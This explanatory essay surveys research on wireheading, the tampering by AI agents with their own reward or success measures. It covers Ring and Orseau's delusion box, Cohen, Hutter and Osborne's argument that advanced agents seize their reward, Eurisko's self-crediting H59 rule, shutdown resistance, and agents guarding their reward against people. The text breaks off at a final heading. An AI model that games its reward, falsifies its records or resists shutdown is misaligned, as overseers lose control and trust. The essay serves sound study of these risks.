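# Wireheading and the stability of goals defined as maximising a measured internal quantity

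## What it means for a goal to be a measured quantity

Wireheading means raising an internal measure of success by acting directly on the measure, without achieving what it is meant to record. The problem arises for any agent whose goal is to maximise a number inside itself, such as a pleasure level or a score. The agent usually has other needs too, like staying in working order and out of danger. Researchers disagree about whether those needs can limit its pursuit of the number, or whether it will take control of the number and meet those needs only as far as the number depends on them.

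Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, traces the word "wirehead" to 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a lever that sent current through an electrode in the brain. In 1969, Larry Niven wrote a science-fiction story whose characters send current to their own pleasure centres.

### Basic terms

In AI theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions by some rule. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami set out the standard picture in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019). At each time step, the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. The reward signal is the number actually recorded, whatever caused it. The reward function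 is the rule or program that turns information about the world into that signal. The distinction matters because a fault, or the agent itself, can change the recorded number without changing the rule the designers wrote.

A reinforcement learner aims at the largest total of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each further step into the future. Delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its weight to about 35 per cent of what it was if γ is 0.9, and to about 90 per cent if γ is 0.99.

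A utility function also uses numbers, but it ranks outcomes, and the ranking need not depend on any signal the agent receives. For example, a person can prefer that their children prosper after their death, even though they will never know whether it happens. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes present reinforcement learners, which have expected reward as their only goal and may wirehead, from a possible future design whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs.

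### A machine with a satisfaction register

Suppose a machine keeps a building clean. One cell of its memory, the satisfaction register, holds a number from 0 to 100. A program computes this number from camera images, and the less dirt they show, the higher the number. The machine's health is the condition of its bearings and battery, which need upkeep. Its security is its protection from accidents and from people who can switch it off. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, uses a similar example in which a counter in the agent's head determines how satisfied the agent is.

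The instruction "maximise satisfaction" can mean three things for this machine. The first is "make the register show a high number", which the machine can fully achieve by writing 100 into the memory cell. The second is "bring about what the present measure would score highly". Overwriting the cell does not achieve this, because the present program would still give a dirty building a low score, but pushing the dirt into a cupboard, out of the cameras' view, works very well. The third is "bring about the state that the designers built the measure to track", which requires a clean building. An agent that interprets the instruction in the first way is a signal-maximising agent.

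While the machine can only clean, all three readings lead to the same behaviour, so an observer could not tell which one it follows. They lead to different behaviour once it can reach the register or find a cupboard. Moving the measure further inside the machine does not remove the difficulty. Majha and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward a cleaning robot for what it believes about the room, so that it gains nothing by closing its eyes. But they point out that a belief is also stored in memory, and a sufficiently sophisticated robot might edit it instead.

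The cupboard example is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule. In wireheading, the agent alters the scoring process itself. Majha and colleagues keep the two apart by calling the exploitation of a flawed reward function "specification gaming". Their example is a program that was meant to win a boat race but learned to circle one spot, collecting a stray reward, and never headed for the finish line. The score counter was working correctly, so a better rule would have fixed the problem, but it would not help against an agent that can write to the register where its score is stored.

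### Final goals and means

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to attain something else. Health and security can be either. Omohundro (2008) argued that the nature of goal-driven systems would lead even a chess-playing robot to resist shutdown without being programmed to. The robot cannot win games while it is off, so security is an instrumental goal for it.

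The value of a means depends on the discount factor. In an invented example, the machine's only final goal is a high register reading. If it cleans and services its body, the register reads 60 at every step indefinitely. If it overwrites the register and skips the servicing, the register reads 100 for fifty steps, then the body fails and the readings stop.

With γ at 0.9, the discounted total is 600 for cleaning and about 995 for the override, so the machine neglects its body. With γ at 0.99, the totals are 6,000 and about 3,950, so it maintains its body. Its final goal is the same in both cases. If it can overwrite the register and also keep up the servicing, it collects 100 at every step indefinitely, which is better than both alternatives at either discount factor. In that case, it maintains its body but stops cleaning.

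### Two kinds of stability

That last case shows that a goal can be stable in its content or in the conduct it produces, and neither guarantees the other. A signal-maximising machine that cleans for ten years and overwrites its register on the day it gains access has had the same goal throughout. Its designers would still call it unstable, because they were judging it by how well it cleaned.

Conversely, an update might shift the machine's final goal from a clean building to a high reading while a lock still protects the register, and the machine would go on cleaning as before. Theorists use the term goal-content integrity for an agent's tendency to protect its present final goals from change. The term covers only the content of those goals, so a signal-maximising agent could have perfect goal-content integrity and still abandon every task its designers gave it.

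### Four kinds of constraint

"Constrained" is an even looser term, used for at least four arrangements that behave differently when an override becomes available. If health is scored out of 100 for the same two courses of action, cleaning and servicing yields a register reading of 60 and a health score of 90, while the override without servicing yields a reading of 100 and a health score of 20.

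| Other goals constrain satisfaction because they are… | How the machine compares its options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| weighed against it | register reading plus w times health | cleaning and servicing wins if w is above 4/7, or about 0.57 |
| free to decide once it reaches a cap | readings above 60 add nothing | the options tie on satisfaction, so any weight on health, however small, settles the matter |
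| ranked above it | health first, with the register only breaking ties | cleaning and servicing wins, however high the register can go |
| protected by a prohibition | overwriting the register is not an available option | cleaning and servicing wins, provided the ban covers every route to the register |

Weighing is the most familiar arrangement. Yampolskiy remarks that survival requires balancing the rewards for different actions, because a person who found relieving hunger too rewarding would start chewing on their own arm. But a weight protects health only if the register has a modest upper limit. Majha and colleagues built small simulated grids with a tile that, once the agent stepped on it, replaced every later reward with the largest number the programming language could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. Agents that could plan far enough ahead consistently went for the tile. If 10¹⁶ replaced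 100 in the table's first row, w would have to exceed roughly 140 trillion before servicing scored higher.

A cap removes the incentive to pursue enormous numbers but not the incentive to reach 60 by an easy route, and a machine with no other final goal would have no reason to prefer cleaning. Under a strict ranking that always puts more health first, the machine will polish its bearings for as long as polishing does any good and may never reach the floors. A prohibition rules out only what its wording covers, so a ban on writing to the memory cell would still allow the machine to tape a photograph of a clean floor over the camera.

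All of this assumes that health is a final goal and that "health" means the actual condition of the body. If the machine instead aims at a high reading on a health gauge, that goal is ambiguous in the same way as "maximise satisfaction", and one override can satisfy both goals.

### Eurisko

Machines produced cases of this kind long before anyone built a capable general agent. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived the program Eurisko in 1976 to discover new concepts and heuristics, which are rules of thumb for searching. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that the program stored each concept as a record with labelled slots, including a figure for worth between 0 and 1,000. Heuristics were stored in the same form, so they could examine and rewrite one another.

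The worth figures often reflected how useful something was. Lenat applied the program to a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. A weapon called the energy gun started with a worth of 500, which fell to 100 after many simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to it.

Then the worth of H59, a heuristic the program had produced, rose quickly to 999. Lenat was excited but at first could not see why it was so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 entered its own name as one of the discoverers. George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), adds that the rule performed no useful function. Omohundro, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, called it a "parasite" rule.

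Eurisko's fleet in the war game exploited the game's rules as they stood, whereas H59 falsified the records that Eurisko used to work out the value of its own rules. In the game, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. If the game were a test of naval design, this would be reward hacking, but Lenat was content with it because he wanted to win the tournament.

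Lenat found this sort of cheating hard to stop because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguards he added to it. He settled on a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Yampolskiy expects similar barriers to work for early systems but to fail against superintelligent ones, which could break the barriers or manipulate the people who maintain them.

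Yampolskiy also quotes Lenat's recollection that he would leave Eurisko running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. The program had modified its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as highly as making productive discoveries, and it could meet that goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Lenat's journal article on Eurisko does not include this episode, so the account depends on the quotation. If the account is accurate, the content of the goal changed and the program's behaviour changed as a result. In the H59 case, the official standard stayed the same, but the figure no longer reflected real usefulness.

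Neither case tells us much about agents that plan. H59 did not foresee its own rise: the program made new rules by altering old ones, and a scoring system that a rule could edit promoted a rule that edited it. What the episode does establish is that inflating a measure takes no intention and very little intelligence, only access. Whether an agent that understood its situation would use such access, and what would become of its health and security if it did, is the subject of four competing positions:

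- An agent whose final goal is a high signal will take control of the signal once it can, and will then protect its health and security only as means of keeping the reading high.
- An agent judges every possible change, including a change to its register or its goals, by the goals it has now, which is why Omohundro's abstract on his site Self-Aware Systems (2007) predicts that almost all systems will protect both their utility functions and the systems that measure utility.
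- An agent with several final goals can keep them in lasting balance if each goal has a limit or matters less the better it is served, because no single reading is then worth the loss of all the others.
- Training an agent with rewards shapes what it does without necessarily making reward something it pursues, and for that reason proponents of shard theory, an account of how learning forms values, are among those who, as AISafety.info notes, think wireheading unlikely.

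## The view that the signal wins and other goals survive only as means

It is an open question whether every sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would take control of its own reward signal. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note that the answer affects how far developers can scale up reinforcement learning.

The case for expecting this outcome has two main parts. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out what an ideally intelligent agent would do if its designers had already made the signal its goal. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would also settle on the signal if it had to discover what its reward consisted of.

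### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of intelligence that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and discards those that its experience contradicts. No real computer could run AIXI, but the idealisation is useful because nobody can attribute the agent's behaviour to a lack of intelligence.

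Every agent in the paper chooses the action with the highest value, which it finds by looking ahead:

value of a history = w × u + value of the best next action

A history is the record of all actions and observations up to some point. Its utility is u, and w is the weight the agent gives to a future step. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The agents differ only in u and w.

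Every observation passes through the delusion box before it reaches the agent. One part of each action goes out into the world, and the other is a short program that the box runs on the incoming observation. At first, the program passes everything on unchanged. For the cleaning machine, the box would be a filter between its camera and its memory, and the machine could reprogram that filter. Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any shortcut of this kind, including an agent reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

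| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward contained in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | observations that count as achieving its goal, which can happen only once | feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts |
| Prediction-seeking | each input that it predicts correctly | feeds itself a predictable sequence |
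| Knowledge-seeking | observations that rule out possible worlds | does not use it consistently |

The agents do not know in advance that the box exists, so they have to become confident enough to bet on it. Suppose the reinforcement learner believes in the box with probability P and expects a reward of r per step if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, because Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest work would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

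P > 1 / (2 − r)

The threshold is about 71 per cent if honest work yields a reward of 0.6, and about 95 per cent if it yields 0.95. A higher reward for honest work makes the agent wait for stronger evidence, but the agent will use the box once it is certain of it, unless honest work already yields the maximum.

The goal-seeking agent needs far less evidence. It halves the weight of success with every step of delay, so a quick fake is worth much more than a slow achievement. If three observations are enough to fake success and the real thing takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. Ring and Orseau define this agent's success by its observations alone, rather than by the state of the world, so it has the same incentive to fake them as the reinforcement learner.

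The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best design for a general intelligence.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small working approximations of such agents that run in a web browser. Two knowledge-seekers that valued unpredictable observations settled on the only random square in a maze and stopped exploring. They covered about 66 per cent of the maze in 200 steps, compared with about 77 per cent for a version that valued only information gained, though results varied widely between runs. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker also prefers unpredictable inputs, but it avoids this problem because every possible world in their model is a deterministic program.

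Aslanides also built a demonstration of wireheading. A reward-maximising agent that planned six steps ahead searched a maze for a dispenser square that gave a reward three times in four. Another square let the agent alter its sensors to inflate every later reward, like the tile in Majha and colleagues' grids. The agent explored normally until that square came within six steps, then dropped the search and went straight to it. Afterwards, every action gave the maximum reward, so the agent had no further incentive to do anything useful. The demonstration illustrates the mechanism, but it is little evidence of how often real systems will meet such an opportunity, because Aslanides put the square there for the agent to find.

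### When the agent can be destroyed

So far, the agents have nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau next placed each agent's program code inside the world, where events could overwrite it. They also added a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

Ring and Orseau then considered a simple case in which the reinforcement learner either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The intact agent sets its reward to 1, while the simpleton receives 0. The reinforcement learner therefore gets its full reward at exactly the steps when the survival agent gets its own, so the two have the same best plan. They show this for agents that already know how their world works, and think it reasonable to expect that agents that have to learn would come to behave the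 same way. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems.

The equivalence depends on how badly the simpleton does. If the replacement program also set the reward to 1, the original agent would lose nothing by being replaced and would have no reason to resist, because it values even its own survival only for the readings that survival brings.

A wireheaded reinforcement learner is also well equipped to survive. It needs to falsify only the reward in each observation, so it can still see danger coming. Ring and Orseau point out that this makes it unlike a human drug user, who loses some capacity to reason. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them to threats. A goal-seeking agent might therefore hide, remove threats or negotiate for its safety before using the delusion box.

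The goal of survival can also make an agent timid. If the survival agent comes to believe that an action would erase its code for one step, it stops trying that action, so it never finds out if the danger later disappears.

### An agent that has to work out what reward is

Ring and Orseau defined their reinforcement learner's utility function in terms of its reward signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne considered an agent that had to infer from experience what its rewards depended on. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

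Imagine a box with a screen that shows, as a number from 0 to 1, how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the screen, and whatever number the camera reads becomes the agent's reward. To plan for high rewards, the agent needs a theory of where they come from, and two theories fit everything it has experienced:

- Reward equals the number on the screen.
- Reward equals the number that the camera sees.

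The designers hope the agent will adopt the theory that its reward is the number on the screen, because it would then expect to gain reward only by improving the world. But the agent can test this against the theory that its reward is the number the camera records, by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. The recorded reward will be 1 whatever the screen shows, which refutes the screen theory. The agent then works to control what the camera records. A more accurate screen would not prevent this, because the reward always reaches the agent through the camera.

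The argument needs six assumptions:

- **Hypotheses.** The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of its environment. A system that never considers where its reward comes from will not think of the camera theory.
- **Rational learning.** It understands what it could gain or lose by finding out more, and acts accordingly.
- **No strong prior bias.** It does not start out strongly convinced that the screen theory is right.
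- **A cheap test.** The experiment risks little reward on either theory. A moment behind a sheet of paper costs almost nothing, but the agent might hold back if people would switch it off for trying.
- **A rich set of actions.** Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, notes that this fails for simple systems with restricted actions, but that internet access could open up many complex ones.
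- **Winning.** A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent, such as the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The assumption about prior bias seems the most open to dispute. In a 2026 presentation, de Font Reaulx suggests that reward signals give an agent evidence about what has basic value for it, but do not constitute that value. By basic value he means whatever quantity drives the agent's motivation. His example is Kurt, who optimises for holiness and whose psychology makes sense even if nothing in the world is holy. An agent that treated reward as evidence could conclude from the sheet of paper that its camera was easy to fool, and give no weight to the "1".

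Experience alone could not settle which reading was right, because every reward the agent records will match what the camera saw. The agent would have to start with the belief that some rewards are misleading, and that belief would have to come from its designers or its training. The argument also depends on the agent planning to obtain reward. *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview from Hear This Idea, discusses whether trained systems do this.

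### What becomes of health

Ring and Orseau's agents are either intact or overwritten, but a body can also be partly damaged, and repairs take resources. Suppose that the machine has taken control of its register, which now gives a reward of 1 at every step until the machine breaks down for good. Without upkeep, the machine has a 5 per cent risk of breaking down at each step. Upkeep reduces the reward by 10 per cent but cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent.

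If V is the total discounted reward that the machine can expect, and s is its chance of surviving each step, then V consists of the reward now plus the same prospect one step later, discounted and reduced by the risk of not getting there:

V = reward + γ × s × V, so V = reward / (1 − γ × s)

| Discount factor | Neglect | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 16.8 | 0.9 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 81.9 |
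| γ = 0.5 | 1 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 1.90 | 0.9 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 1.80 |

Both machines have the same final goal, but only the far-sighted one protects itself. The behaviour changes at a discount factor (γ) of about 0.69. With γ at 0.99, the machine would give up as much as 82 per cent of its reward for the same reduction in risk, while with γ at 0.5 it would give up less than 5 per cent.

The machine maintains its body only because upkeep yields more reward than neglect, though an observer who saw it spend four-fifths of its income on maintenance might well conclude that it valued its health. Suppose it gets a third option, which is to scrap its arms, wheels and microphones and seal the register in a vault with a power supply. If the risk is again 0.1 per cent per step and the vault uses up only 5 per cent of the reward, this option is worth about 86.4 with γ at 0.99. The far-sighted machine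 prefers it to keeping its body in good order, which is worth 81.9. If health were one of its final goals, the loss of most of its body would count against the plan.

Whether the machine maintains itself also depends on the scale of the rewards. The formula counts everything after a breakdown as 0, so a machine with a reading of 1 has a reason to avoid breaking down. If the register ran from −1 to 0 instead, its best possible reading would be worth the same as being broken, and the machine would have no reason to maintain itself.

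### Guarding the register

The same calculation applies to security if the risk comes from accidents, or from people who might switch the machine off or restore the original reward. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Self-preservation is one of them, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess-playing robot would resist shutdown. On this reasoning, a signal-maximising agent would guard its register and gather any resources that helped it do so.

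Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals can be. If so, high intelligence would not necessarily lead an agent to reject maximising a number in a memory cell as pointless. Bostrom also notes that software that can easily copy itself or change bodies need not care about any particular body, as long as something continues to pursue its goals. A signal-maximising program might therefore treat its current hardware as expendable.

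In the version of their essay that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that never stops trying to make it more likely that the camera will keep seeing a 1 for ever. It can always use more energy to reduce the risk of damage to the camera, so it builds a fortress around it and competes with people for the energy they need to live. Yampolskiy similarly warns that a system might subdue or kill everyone who could interfere with its reward or, if its register had no upper limit, turn all available matter into memory to store a larger number.

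Yampolskiy also reports the opposite prediction. Some people believe that any system able to understand and change itself would reward itself directly and lose all drive to do anything useful. Nobody would have a reason to invest in such a machine, but it would be harmless. Aslanides's agent seems to fit this description after it alters its sensors. However, nothing in the maze could take its reward away, so the demonstration cannot show what the agent would have done if its reward were threatened.

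Part of the disagreement is about what the agent maximises. If its goal is a high reading now, it can achieve that with a single write to the register and has no reason to care what happens next. If its goal is the sum of all future readings, it has a reason to protect each later step. An agent could also overwrite the stored total of its rewards without changing the individual rewards. If it only wanted the total to read the maximum once, it would then be finished. If it wanted the total to stay there, it would still have to defend the memory cell that stores it.

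The blog post *Superintelligence and wireheading* finds the same issue inside agents whose values concern the state of the world. In its example, one module rates the available plans and another picks the plan with the highest rating. If the picking module became very capable, it might tamper with the rating module to get higher ratings, then protect the altered module so that the high ratings continue. A commenter objects that nobody has explained why the picking module would be trained to improve future decisions when its job is to make the present one well. If it optimises only the present decision, it has no reason to protect future ratings.

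For an agent that does add up future rewards, the horizon and the remaining risk determine how much protection is worth. Suppose the register pays 1 per step and the agent has a 0.1 per cent risk of losing it at each step. The formula from the upkeep example gives the largest share of its reward that it would pay to cut that risk to 0.01 per cent:

| Discount factor | Largest share it would pay |
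|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.09% |
| γ = 0.99 | 8.1% |
| γ = 0.9999 | 81.8% |

These figures assume that an agent gives up some reward when it guards the register, which may not be true. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner can hold its reward at 1 and still use the other part of each action to do something in the world. If guarding the register doesn't reduce reward, even a short-sighted agent will prefer it to idleness, as long as it gives the next step any weight. Such an agent would be completely passive only if it could do nothing to reduce its risk or couldn't tell what would help. Those conditions hold in a small maze but are unlikely to hold for a capable agent on real hardware that people can unplug, so the prediction that a wireheaded agent would be harmless seems weak unless the agent cares only about the present reading.

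Hiding or negotiating might be safer for the agent than fighting people, which could get it destroyed. Suppose the agent has already reduced its risk of destruction to 0.01 per cent per step and is considering a single attempt to remove all remaining threats. Success would reduce the risk to zero, and failure would destroy the agent.

With γ at 0.99, success would raise the value of the agent's future only from about 99 to 100, so the attempt is worth making only if the chance of failure is below about 1 per cent. With γ at 0.9999, success would raise that value from about 5,000 to 10,000, and the agent would accept an almost 50 per cent chance of failure. The prediction of open conflict therefore holds only if the agent is either extremely patient or very likely to win, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's sixth assumption supplies the second condition.

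### From self-preservation to power

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to the step from "power would be useful" to "the agent will seize it". He separates three claims that arguments about instrumental convergence often run together:

- **Goal Realization.** Some things, such as money or power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
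- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one.

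Thorstad then examines two attempts to prove that AI systems would tend to seek power. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that adds up the value it places on each region. The agent will strip resources from any region it does not care about whenever it can use them to gain more value elsewhere. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He thinks the result tells us little about agents that do care about people.

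A signal-maximising agent, however, is by definition indifferent to everything that does not affect its reading. Thorstad's bank-robbery example does not apply to it, because it has no other final goals to restrain it. His objection does cast doubt on whether the systems people actually build will have such a narrow goal.

The other attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, models an agent that moves between states with different rewards, where shutdown is a state it cannot leave. They proved that for most ways of assigning the rewards, the agent does better by keeping more states within reach, so most agents of this kind would avoid shutdown.

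Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, replaces the single shutdown state. An agent that enters can never leave, but it has so many options inside that, by the same counting method, most agents would enter. Either an intelligent agent would recognise the trick, in which case counting states predicts its behaviour poorly, or it would not, in which case designers could make it harmless by telling it about Dreamland.

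The arguments about guarding a register avoid this problem because they concern what serves one known goal and don't depend on counting possible goals. But some of Thorstad's other challenges apply to them. He complains that theorists shift their premises, proving that an agent would avoid shutdown and then concluding that it would take control. Ring and Orseau's result has a similar limit, since they equate a wireheaded agent with one that wants to survive, and such an agent might spend its life hiding. Cohen and Hutter's fortress also requires assuming that the agent could gain that much power and that people could not stop it.

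Thorstad also describes a "wise fool problem", in which theorists assume an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but model its motives with simple forms of reinforcement learning. Existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so he thinks theorists need to argue for, rather than assume, the claim that more advanced systems would be unmoved by the reasons against disempowering people. Moral understanding alone would not restrain an agent whose only final goal was its register, because it could know that an act was wrong and still have no motive to avoid it. But if the agent also cared about the people outside the fortress for their own sake, the harm to them would count against building it.

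## The view that an agent judges changes by its present goals

An agent that cared about the people outside its fortress would have a reason to go on caring about them, because a later version of it that had stopped caring might let them come to harm. The second position applies the same reasoning to wireheading. An agent whose present goals concern the world will usually see taking control of its register as a bad outcome.

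Discussions of this view usually start with *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Omohundro predicts that intelligent systems will protect their goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the reason that a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent still pursue it. Bostrom, who calls this goal-content integrity, makes the same case but dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that people have no drive to fill in tax returns, but most do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of much else that they want.

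The argument covers only final goals. The cleaning machine should be happy to swap its mop for a better one, or to drop the subgoal of mopping altogether if vacuuming works better. Bostrom also lists four situations in which an agent might change even its final goals on purpose:

- Other agents can see its goals, so it adopts the final goal of keeping its promises in order to win their trust.
- Other agents have preferences about its goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate.
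- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts out of compassion.
- Part of its utility function costs a lot to store and will almost never affect a decision.

None of these gives an agent a reason to make a high reading its goal merely because one is easy to get.

### Hibbard's argument from health

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard applies the argument to himself. He says he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict from his model of the world that addiction would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his relations with his wife and other people close to him. He values these things now, so he counts the change as a loss, even though the addict he would become might not.

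Some invented figures show what the argument depends on. Suppose a person rates pleasure, health and family life out of 100. Without the drug, the ratings would be 60, 80 and 80. With it, they would be 100, 20 and 10.

| Weights used to compare the two lives | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Present weights: 20% pleasure, 40% health, 40% family | 76 | 32 |
| The addict's weights: 100% pleasure | 60 | 100 |

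The person refuses the drug because they judge it by their present weights. Once addicted, they would judge treatment by the weights in the second row and refuse it. Goal-content integrity therefore helps prevent addiction but also helps preserve it once it has begun.

Even knowing exactly what the drug would do, the person would take it if pleasure made up more than about 62 per cent of their present weights, with the rest split evenly between health and family. Hibbard's argument works for someone who already values health strongly enough for its own sake.

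### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard's remarks about addiction rest on an agent design he had published a year earlier. Ring and Orseau's agents used the delusion box because their utility depended on their observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent instead learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then assign utility to the states that the model describes.

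He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his mental model, which he built from observations. If he watches a film, he sees and hears things that are not happening, but they don't change his beliefs about the dogs.

The agent cannot be certain about the hidden states of its environment, so it averages over the possibilities:

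utility of a history = sum over possible hidden states of (probability of those states, given the history and the model × their utility)

In one of Hibbard's worked examples, a variable behaves like a switch that takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent receives a utility of 1 whenever its previous guess matches the switch, and it can overwrite its own view of the switch with any value.

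An agent that keeps watching can predict the switch correctly on three steps out of four and is right half the time on the fourth. Its average utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its view, it has to guess on every step and averages 0.5, so it doesn't overwrite it.

By overwriting its observations, the agent would lose information it needs and gain nothing, because its utility depends on the switch itself. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer value observing. Such an agent would have no reason either to deceive itself or to avoid doing so.

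The difficulty is telling the agent which part of its model to care about. The designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what it should look for. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find parts of its model that match the descriptions of John Smith and of "healthy". If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching. Hibbard concedes that the method will not work in arbitrary environments, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions.

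The cleaning machine could also match a description to the wrong thing. A good model of its surroundings would contain both the state of the floors and its camera's picture of them. If the machine matched "clean floors" to the picture, its utility would come from a model, as Hibbard proposes, but it would still have an incentive to control the camera. The same ambiguity exists between Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's two theories of reward.

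Hibbard accepts that his agents need accurate models, but says that inaccurate ones would cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply for errors of fact, but it doesn't cover a machine whose goal depends on the wrong part of an accurate model. That machine predicts everything correctly, including what will happen when it tapes a photograph over the lens.

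### Three ways to judge a change of goals

Hibbard also proved that an agent would not bypass its own utility function by rewriting it, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined the question more closely. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can choose any utility function at any time. What it chooses depends on how it calculates the value of its options, and the paper compares three methods:

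- A **hedonistic** agent rates each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent rates the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes about itself.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how its altered self would act.

Suppose the cleaning machine's present utility function gives 0.6 for each step of cleaning. It could switch to a function that gives 1 whatever happens. From the next step onwards, it would stop cleaning, and the building would score 0 by the old function. With γ at 0.9, the three methods give these totals:

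| Method | Keep the present function | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 | switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | keeps |

The hedonistic agent switches because the new function will do the rating. The paper illustrates this with a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command that permanently sets its own utility to 1. The paper leaves open whether the program would then defend that setting or not mind being shut down.

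The result holds even for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how the switch will change its behaviour, because the agent still rates that behaviour by the new function.

The ignorant agent has the right standard but does not recognise what it could lose. Because it expects to keep working as before, it might damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its own computer.

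For the realistic agent, the paper proves that under every best plan, the agent's future actions are as good by its original utility function as they would have been without any changes. The proof is by contradiction. If a best plan included a change that would lead the agent to act worse by that function in some situation that might arise, the same plan without the change would score higher, so the first plan could not have been the best.

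Hibbard had shown only that not modifying itself was among the agent's best options, and assumed that the agent would break ties in favour of no change. The later proof does not require this assumption, and it also allows harmless changes, such as rewriting a program to run faster. Designers therefore do not have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological, because they measure performance by the same quantity that these agents maximise. They also assume that an agent knows what each modification would do to it, but in practice it would have to learn this. The more useful finding is that two agents with the same utility function and the same intelligence can make opposite choices about whether to keep that function, depending on their method of calculation.

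In the chess example, however, the program's original utility function is its reward. A realistic version would not set its utility to 1, because it would then stop earning rewards from chess. But the theorem does not rule out its altering the chess program to report a win after every move, as the paper acknowledges in a note.

### Learning what the reward stands for

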